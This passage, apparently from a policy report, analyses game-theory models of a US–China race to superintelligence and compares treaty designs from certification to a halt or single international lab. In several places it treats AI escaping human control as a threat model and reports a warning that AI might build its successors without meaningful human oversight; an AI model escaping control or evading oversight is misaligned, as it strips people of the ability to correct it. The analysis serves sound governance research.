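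In both RAND papers, shared danger makes restraint rational. They differ on whether a long relationship helps, probably because they allow states different moves. The grim trigger deters cheating because the cheater still has to face a hostile rival afterwards. A state that could disable its rival with a strike or a new weapon would have less reason to fear retaliation.

### Whether a race defeats itself

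In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing undermines itself. They take their first two premises from people who want the United States to race and don't defend either one.

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments know this, and they act rationally to protect their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see a superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might go to war to stop it.
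4. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the conditions that would make it decisive also make an escape more likely.
5. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.
6. So informed, rational states prefer joint restraint to a race, and will race only if they expect others to.

The third premise follows from what a decisive advantage requires. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or step in early, so the advantage must come from a sudden leap, and it must also defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to build a system that gives this advantage without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs huge data centres.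 Or the rival might think it could win, which means the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Spying by the rival doesn't remove the problem, because it either helps the rival keep pace or fails and gives it more reason to attack.

The fourth premise depends on the same leap. Safety methods that work on today's systems may fail on far more capable ones, and a very fast advance leaves little time to invent new ones. A race makes this worse by moving people and money away from safety research.

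Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this game only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Verification can therefore be far from perfect, because it only has to raise each state's confidence that the other will hold back, not change what either state wants.

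The weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Someone who favours racing would say that a state gains more from building superintelligence alone and keeping control of it than from joint restraint. If that payoff were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Premises 3 to 5 are supposed to rule this out. The fifth is the least secure, because leaders who expect to control the system may not mind that it concentrates power in their hands. The fourth depends on how likely the system is to escape, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

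Their example shows how much the decision depends on such estimates. In it, a government puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 percent. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

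Racing is unattractive partly because a rival might attack, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement. This creates a difficulty for a regime meant to prevent war, because an agreement that made attacks unthinkable would remove one of the reasons for keeping it.

### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out how bad losing control of AI must be before a state would choose to pause. Each of two states either races, accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes no risk. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, everyone suffers a harm of C, which can be greater than 1.

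Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and s the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. The number σ measures how loosely the outcome depends on who is ahead, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much speed a racing state gains over one that pauses. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1

It prefers to pause even if the rival races if

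C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1

The following results come from putting W = 1 and σ = 0.1 into these formulas, for three sizes of lead.

| Leader's chance of winning on equal terms | Only mutual racing is stable | Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable | Leader pauses, laggard races | Only mutual pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
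| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When the two states are level, diplomacy could tip them toward racing or holding back in a wide range of cases. When one has a clear lead, it can pause, because it is likely to win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard sees its best chance in cutting corners on safety while the leader waits. A treaty then needs to offer the laggard something in return for holding back, since better verification would only confirm that it is racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind in a simplified race also tended to cut corners.

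A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls to 0.7 while the states are level, mutual pausing becomes stable at C = 0.8 and racing stops being stable above C = 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can count on winning with a small advantage.

In this model, "pausing" is closer to careful development than to a halt, so "moratorium" is too strong a word for it. One of the two states always builds superintelligence, even when both pause, and a pause removes all the risk. In the last row of the table, a leader that pauses while its rival races still wins 62 percent of the time. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for everyone and might end before anyone had solved the safety problem, so it is less attractive than it appears from these figures. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible,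 but in the formulas it only affects who wins.

Nobody can measure C, so the practical question is what governments believe about it. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They cite statements by leading researchers, the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present. Polls are weak evidence of what leaders would do in a race they thought they could win, and the American refusal to discuss global governance is evidence against their view.

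### When companies set the pace

In the United States, companies mostly decide how fast AI advances, though the models so far assume that governments do. Some of these companies' leaders now say they want to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for this in September 2026, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do so without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single rate of disaster that sums up how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point. If α is the rate at which a firm's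 own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, there are three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing without limit is no longer stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leading firm whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 if it slows down itself and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep a selfish firm racing. Faster safety research helps because it lets firms advance quickly without taking risks.

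In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader that stops racing waits while the follower runs at full speed until it catches up, and then the two advance together. A company might accept this to protect its profits, but a government that fears domination would find it much harder to let a rival draw level. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the leader's willingness to wait seems the least likely part to carry over.

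Companies in this model also ignore most of the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, because they lose only their own future profits. Governments ought to care more about that harm, but they have short-term pressures too. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

### What each side knows about the other

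*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest model in this group, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, transparency also raises the danger, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

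Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found that the effect can go either way, because rivals compete more dangerously when they discover they are close in capability but can relax when they discover they are far apart. In their model, making capabilities public is safer than each side knowing only its own, unless a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. Many people expect a race to superintelligence to be like that, so the earlier warning still applies to the case that worries governments most.

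Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider firms whose newest models stay hidden until release, so a firm can race unseen for a period L and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. In the middle range of hazard, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if L is short enough, so openness about internal models helps. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does, and poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up first.

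These findings are compatible because the two models deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong and his co-authors study teams that race whatever happens, so news about who is ahead can only change how recklessly they do it. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that will hold back if others do, so news about a rival's conduct makes restraint possible. Reporting whether each state is keeping its promise should therefore be safer than publishing how capable its systems are. The two are hard to separate in practice, because evidence that a state has stayed below a limit also shows roughly how capable its systems are.

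The encyclopedia entry *ai race* warns that if teams come to believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt habits of secrecy that make it harder for rivals to trust one another.

### When states disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Suppose one puts the shared harm from haste at 25 and the other at 10, with the other numbers as before. The less worried country hurries whatever its rival does. The more worried country would prefer that both be cautious, but it knows its rival will hurry, so it hurries too (for a payoff of 35 rather than 19). Both countries also hurry if both are worried but each wrongly believes the other is not. A joint scientific assessment could help in both cases, provided each government knows that the other accepts it.

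*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines the last stage of a race, when a state must either deploy AGI or let its rival do so. In an invented example, the winner takes a prize of 100, the deployment cost is 10, either side's system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 400 for each side. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 − 10 = −10. Letting the rival deploy is worth −80, because the catastrophe would hit both sides. The state therefore deploys, although it expects to lose by it. If the loss from a catastrophe were 800, the two values would be −90 and −160. Deploying first would still be better by 70, so the greater danger would not deter the state. Disagreement about who would be more careful makes this worse, because a state that thinks its rival's system is less safe than its own has more reason to deploy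 first.

Now suppose the state believes that its rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe. With the catastrophe at 400, letting the rival go first is worth −120, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 70 to 110. Tan calls the extra 40 a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to rush. If each side thinks it is the more careful one, both feel this pressure.

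The result depends on treating the rival's deployment as certain. If both states waited, each would get 0 rather than −10. Tan argues that conventional pause agreements won't work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but in this example a believable agreement could secure the gain from waiting. Tan expects verification to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, since a state that knows its rival can't deploy soon has time for safety work. When AGI is close, the same verification could set off a sprint, with the laggard releasing an unsafe system because it can see that it is about to lose.

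### Adding attack to the moves

Of these models, only Root's includes attack. In the others, a state that cannot trust its rival can only race, even though a race can create the motives for attack that Rendall and colleagues describe.

The game with c = 25 changes if states can also attack, a move it has so far left out. Suppose that attacking the rival's programme would give a state a payoff of 40 (another invented number), after allowing for retaliation and the chance of failure. The state's best move then depends on how likely it thinks it is that its rival is holding back.

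| Chance that the rival is holding back | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Value of attacking | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51.8 | 47.8 | 40 | Hold back |
| 50% | 39.5 | 43.0 | 40 | Race |
| 20% | 27.2 | 38.2 | 40 | Attack |

With c = 10, racing is always worth at least 50, so the state never attacks. Greater fear of losing control makes mutual restraint possible, as most of these models find, but it also makes racing so unattractive that a distrustful state may prefer to attack. A campaign to persuade governments that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore lower the risk of war if it came with a way to check on rivals, but could raise it otherwise.

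The value of 40 for an attack may be much too high. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If an attack were worth only 20, racing would be the better choice in every row. The table also leaves out the rival's option to attack, which could push a nervous state to attack first.

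An inspection that finds compliance moves a state towards the top row, while one that finds a serious breach moves it below the bottom row, where holding back is worth only 19. A regime that can detect cheating therefore also needs a response to cheating that both sides would choose over an attack.

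## Choosing what the agreement restricts and who runs it

An agreement has to make holding back worth more to each state than racing or attacking. Its designer must therefore decide how much it forbids and who runs it. The mildest proposals, covered in the next section, only require states to warn one another of large training runs. Under the strictest, one international laboratory would be the only one allowed to build the most advanced AI. A stricter agreement removes more of the danger, but it also requires the leading state to give up more, and that state can refuse to join.

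### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and others, proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. It is partly modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee air safety and leaves them to inspect the airlines. Certified countries could refuse to import AI-made goods from uncertified countries or to sell them chips.

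The United States, as the leading state, would give up very little. It would have to regulate its AI companies to an agreed standard, but it could still let them train models of any size. The standard would help protect against careless companies in countries with weak laws, which are one source of the fear of losing control of AI.

Certification would do much less about domination, because it covers only civilian AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that national standards are hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and that governments sometimes exempt national security work from them. A state that fears domination is worried about exactly that work, so certification would probably leave its incentive to attack unchanged.

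### Trading chips for inspections

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check companies and data centres directly. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The AI agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether projects meet them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. It would not try to stop frontier development.

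Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would agree on testing methods, which would become international standards. The agency would then compare what companies had promised with what they did, and later audit the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, its inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips, checking that nobody had tampered with the built-in monitoring. The IAEA began work in 1957 and did not settle its model rules for inspections until the early 1970s, and a race to superintelligence may not allow that much time.

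A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to accept the agency. It copies a rule in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA checks. Members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so no country could stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that these chips make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, so most of the chip trade would be unaffected.

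The United States would have to accept audits and common standards, but it would keep its lead. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because the United States and China are generally hostile to each other, China objects to American chip controls, and Western countries worry about Chinese spying. Such an agency could make its members' AI safer, but it would not reassure China. Shutting China out of the chip trade could also give it a stronger motive for a preventive attack.

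Belfield replies that existing export controls already cut China off, whereas the new agreement would offer a way back in. That is a fair point, but China would have to satisfy inspectors from a club of its rivals. The offer would weaken China's motive to attack only if China believed it was genuine.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors use the name "NPT+" for arrangements in which a few powers keep a technology, agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else. They find that this is the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for powerful military technology. Great powers like it because it protects their position, but for the same reason it does not stop them from racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits on warheads because one more warhead added little once each side could retaliate after any attack. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a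 similar point, where further advances add little. If it doesn't, restricting the technology to a few powers will not stop the race between them, which is the most dangerous one.

### Requiring permission above a threshold

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which states could keep building more powerful AI as long as auditors found the risks acceptable. Any project that used more than a set amount of training compute would face audits of the model and of the developer's security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause.

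The leading state would lose the final say over when its companies may proceed. It would usually reach a dangerous level first, and so would have to stop first while its rivals caught up. The treaty is aimed at loss of control, but letting rivals catch up would also ease the fear of domination a little and give the leader a reason to stay out. Beijing also has a reason for doubt, because the network that governments formed in 2024 did not include China. A pause order would look impartial to both sides only if a Chinese institute had equal standing in the network.

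Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could finish a training run of 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours, but would need about 20 years for one of 10^25. A low threshold burdens many harmless projects, while a high one may miss dangerous systems, and will miss more of them as better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Members would therefore have to keep revising the threshold, and suggestions for how often range from once a year to every couple of months.

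The audits are the weakest part of the plan. The UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so the treaty needs a rule for unclear results. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, which would cause more pauses, some of them needless. Luca Righetti wants tests that would show unambiguously that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Waiting for such proof would mean fewer pauses, but one might come too late.

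### Halting progress toward superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Four of its researchers have drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward it, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits on training:

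| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approved techniques only, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Under the treaty text, projects in the middle band need approval, but under the accompanying commentary they need only a report. Negotiators would have to settle this, because an approval requirement would give Washington and Beijing a veto over medium-sized AI projects everywhere. The ban starts low enough to cover the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could go on using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the limit by mid-2025.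 Many of these are freely available online, so nobody could recall them.

The draft would also require any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a monitored facility, although its owner could keep it and use it remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold is 16 H100s because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 in under three hours, so the largest sites need constant monitoring. A later section explains how that might work.

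Under the paper's own timetable, the largest sites are on the register on the first day, but clusters as small as 16 chips are not expected to be found until the second year. Many countries would therefore miss the 120-day deadline without meaning to cheat, and a nervous rival could mistake a slow search for concealment.

Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

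The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, training across scattered chips, better AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. A technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These restrictions still look like the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, since a few people can develop a new algorithm without building anything visible by satellite.

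At first, an Executive Council of only the United States and China would govern the agreement, and both would have to agree to any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years. The director-general could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The veto protects each government from being outvoted. But better algorithms make a fixed limit looser in practice every year, and either government could block the tightening needed to make up for this.

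Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they suggest six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports each year and give notice of large training runs.
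3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it under continued supervision.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a small part of stage two. They have not yet agreed to track chips, which is part of stage one.

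The 2026 version acknowledges that under the plan the United States would lose its technological lead, everyone would forgo useful AI, and industry would bear heavy costs. Inspections might also leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. But the halt addresses both of the fears behind an attack, that a superintelligence will escape and that it will help one state dominate the rest, because nobody would build one.

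This benefit lasts only as long as each side believes the other is complying. Concentrated chips are easier to watch and to strike, which the draft treats as an advantage because it deters cheating. The draft also lets members use force as a last resort, which a later section examines. The halt would remove most of the motive for an attack, but it would make an attack easier to carry out if trust broke down.

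The original draft also assumes that the models of August 2025 are too weak to contribute much to building superintelligence, so it focuses on training and leaves people fairly free to use existing models. That assumption has become harder to defend. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Scher and colleagues foresaw that once AI can automate much of its own development, governments would also have to control how people use it, which requires more invasive checks.

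### Creating a single international developer

The most restrictive proposals would allow only one organisation to develop advanced AI. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such an organisation, the Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would ban advanced AI development everywhere else. Scholefield and colleagues describe versions with numerical limits. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10^24 FLOP for the consortium. Tolga Bilge would reserve training from 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban anything larger.

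The idea dates from 1946, when the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposed that an international body control all uranium and thorium, including the mines. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could reliably tell peaceful nuclear work from military work. Emery-Xu and his colleagues think the same reasoning could apply to AI. If no state may own a very large cluster, inspectors don't have to work out what a cluster is computing, because owning one is already a violation. A joint project might also discourage rivals by being too far ahead to catch.

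The leading state would give up more than under any other proposal, because it would have to share its best chips, researchers and methods. The 1946 plan failed, and Emery-Xu and his co-authors are far from certain that an updated version would do better. A single developer would have no rivals to race, so it could take its time over safety, although its AI could still escape control. States would also still fear domination, because one of them might gain control of the organisation, or the organisation might seize power for itself.

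Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest two safeguards. Training runs could require digital keys from all the major powers, so that none could proceed without the others' consent. Members could also put the laboratory somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. This would deliberately build in the threat of attack, but it might still be safer than the present situation, since bombing a shared laboratory in a small neutral country is less likely to start a nuclear war than bombing data centres in China or the United States.

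Whether an international regime reduces the risk of conflict depends on who belongs to it. Belfield describes a joint frontier project run by the United States and its allies. China would see that project as a stronger rival, which could increase its incentive to attack.

### How far the atomic energy agency is a model

The comparison with the IAEA works best for hardware. Frontier AI needs scarce, expensive chips, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium, and inspectors can count both. Chips may even be easier to control at the source. Belfield notes that each item on the main international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Large training sites are also hard to hide. He calculated that, if past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much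 as a city of a million people.

Chips have far more civilian uses than nuclear material, which specialists handle at a limited number of sites, because ordinary people use AI every day. The same chip can run a customer service chatbot in the morning and help train a new model in the afternoon, so counting a country's chips shows its capacity but not how it is using them. The burden depends on where the limit is set. A rule that covers only very large numbers of the newest chips would affect a handful of companies, but MIRI's limit of 16 would also reach universities and small firms.

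The comparison with uranium fails altogether for trained models. Inspectors can notice a theft of enriched uranium because some of the stock is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Running the copy also takes much less computing power than training the model did. An agency could therefore control the creation of new models much better than the spread of existing ones.

An AI agency would also differ politically from the IAEA, whose compulsory inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals outside that system, but an agency meant to prevent a war over AI would have to inspect the United States and China, the two states best able to refuse. Emery-Xu and his co-authors say great powers have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. Scher and colleagues point to a partial counterexample, the hundreds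 of inspections that Washington and Moscow allowed under their missile treaties. But those inspectors counted weapons that both sides already had and understood, while AI inspectors would examine research that might decide who leads.

States also have a particular reason to hide their AI-enabled cyberweapons. These work only as long as the target does not know about them, so listing them compromises them, as Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out.

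### Who has to join

An agreement starts with the United States and China because they lead the field and no limit would hold if either stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Two governments can also reach and amend an agreement faster than a hundred can. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join if Washington and Beijing offer them security and access to AI and threaten to sanction those that stay out.

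The chip-producing states could make the limits enforceable. According to Belfield, the key companies are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. If these countries joined the agreement, a register could include every new chip as it left the factory. Their leverage would shrink if China built a complete chip supply chain of its own, which Belfield thought in 2024 was years if not decades away.

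Taiwan is a problem because China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement could bring Taiwan's chip factories into an AI agreement without settling the island's status.

Other middle powers could supply inspectors, test models and host shared facilities. Each rival may trust a third country's report more than the other's. These countries could also do harm by staying out, because a developer facing limits at home might move to what Belfield calls a "compute haven". He expects that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent import limits. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest giving excluded countries access to the benefits of AI, as the IAEA helps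 countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power.

The leading state has the strongest reasons to refuse an agreement. Emery-Xu and his co-authors argue that a state unsure whether it will win a race has reason to favour limits that would protect it if it lost, but wants them less as it grows more confident of winning. They also doubt that anyone could offer a clear leader enough to give up its lead. Leaders can misjudge how long their lead will last, as President Truman did when he insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb.

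A leader also has to consider where it would stand if the agreement collapsed. Under a cap, the laggard may catch up, and both may then be close to superintelligence when the limits fail. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that caps could intensify a race this way. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives more reason to hope that a leader would slow down, but the leader in that model still expects to win. A designer who wants the leader's signature could therefore ask it to develop AI more carefully rather than stop, or offer it something lasting, such as a permanent veto, and would do best to negotiate before the gap widens further.

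### Political support and opposition in 2026

Support within the AI industry for being able to slow development grew quickly in 2026. In June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. On 28 July AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI backed the work in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

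In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a US law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

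The plan is domestic legislation and would not bind China. If the American lead is about six months, each wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of it, unless China also waited. The plan could still support a treaty, because a government that already has evaluators inside its companies can show a rival an existing system of evaluation.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Some critics who want more regulation share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unrestrained race is dangerous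 but noted that Anthropic was winning it, and objected to letting the industry police itself. An independent regulator would answer much of this criticism but would not satisfy officials who oppose any international limits, such as Kratsios at the White House.

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it would not limit frontier AI. Premier Li Qiang called for the organization, possibly based in Shanghai, in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The proposal stresses shared standards and access to AI for developing countries, so it resembles the part of Belfield's agency that spreads benefits, without the inspectors. Such a body could give China a stake in common rules, but it would give the United States and China no information about each other's laboratories.

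### Matching the agreement to the danger

Neither government appears ready for a halt or a joint laboratory. Every arrangement stricter than certification needs a reliable chip count and tests that both sides accept, so designers can start work on these before choosing the agreement's final form. That choice depends on which fear is stronger and how much the leading state will give up.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who decides | What the leader gives up | Fear it eases most | When to choose it |
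|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified national regulators | Each government inspects its own companies | A world organisation grants certificates | Freedom to leave its companies unregulated | Loss of control by a private developer | Careless companies are the main worry, since it would hardly change the risk of attack |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Agency auditors | Member states, using the agency's findings | Some secrecy at its data centres | Loss of control, especially in countries new to frontier AI | China can join on equal terms, since excluding it could raise the risk of attack |
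| Conditional treaty | AI safety institutes | The network of institutes | The final say over when to proceed | Loss of control | Tests give clear results and both rivals trust the testers |
| Halt on progress | US and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | The United States and China, each with a veto | Its lead | Both loss of control and domination | Both governments think superintelligence is too dangerous to build and can catch a breach in time |
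| Single international developer | Inspectors looking for forbidden clusters | The laboratory's member states | Its lead, best chips and researchers | Both, unless one state captures the laboratory | Rivals would rather share superintelligence than give it up, and each can block a training run |

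## Deciding what states must disclose

The mildest agreement that might affect the risk of an attack would require states to tell one another about their AI programmes without limiting them. A leading state could keep its lead, so it might accept this requirement more readily than a cap or a shared laboratory. But information that reassures one rival could alarm another or help it plan an attack.

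### What states could declare

Governments could choose from at least six kinds of information.

| Declaration | What a rival would learn | How it could affect the risk of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | How large a model the state could train, and how soon | Calms a rival that had guessed too high and alarms one that had guessed too low |
| Large data centres | Where the chips are and what power and cooling they need | Makes later checks easier, but helps an attacker choose targets |
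| Planned training runs | That a stronger model may exist within months | Gives the rival time to respond, peacefully or by force |
| Test results | What a finished model can do and which dangers its developer has found | Can correct an exaggerated fear or confirm that the rival is behind |
| AI used only inside laboratories | How far a developer's best system is ahead of its public ones | Could reassure or alarm more than any other item, because outsiders cannot see these systems |
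| Serious incidents | That a system failed or escaped, and how its owner responded | Helps a rival tell an accident from an attack, but exposes weak safeguards |

Internal use matters because a company can work with its best model for months before releasing it. If that model is helping design its successor, an intelligence explosion could be under way while the company's public products hardly change.

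### What developers already have to disclose

Some governments already require part of this information from developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers of such models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act does not apply to purely military systems.

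California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must publish a report on it that includes the results of their tests for catastrophic risk. According to Brookings, they must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Every three months they send the same office an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

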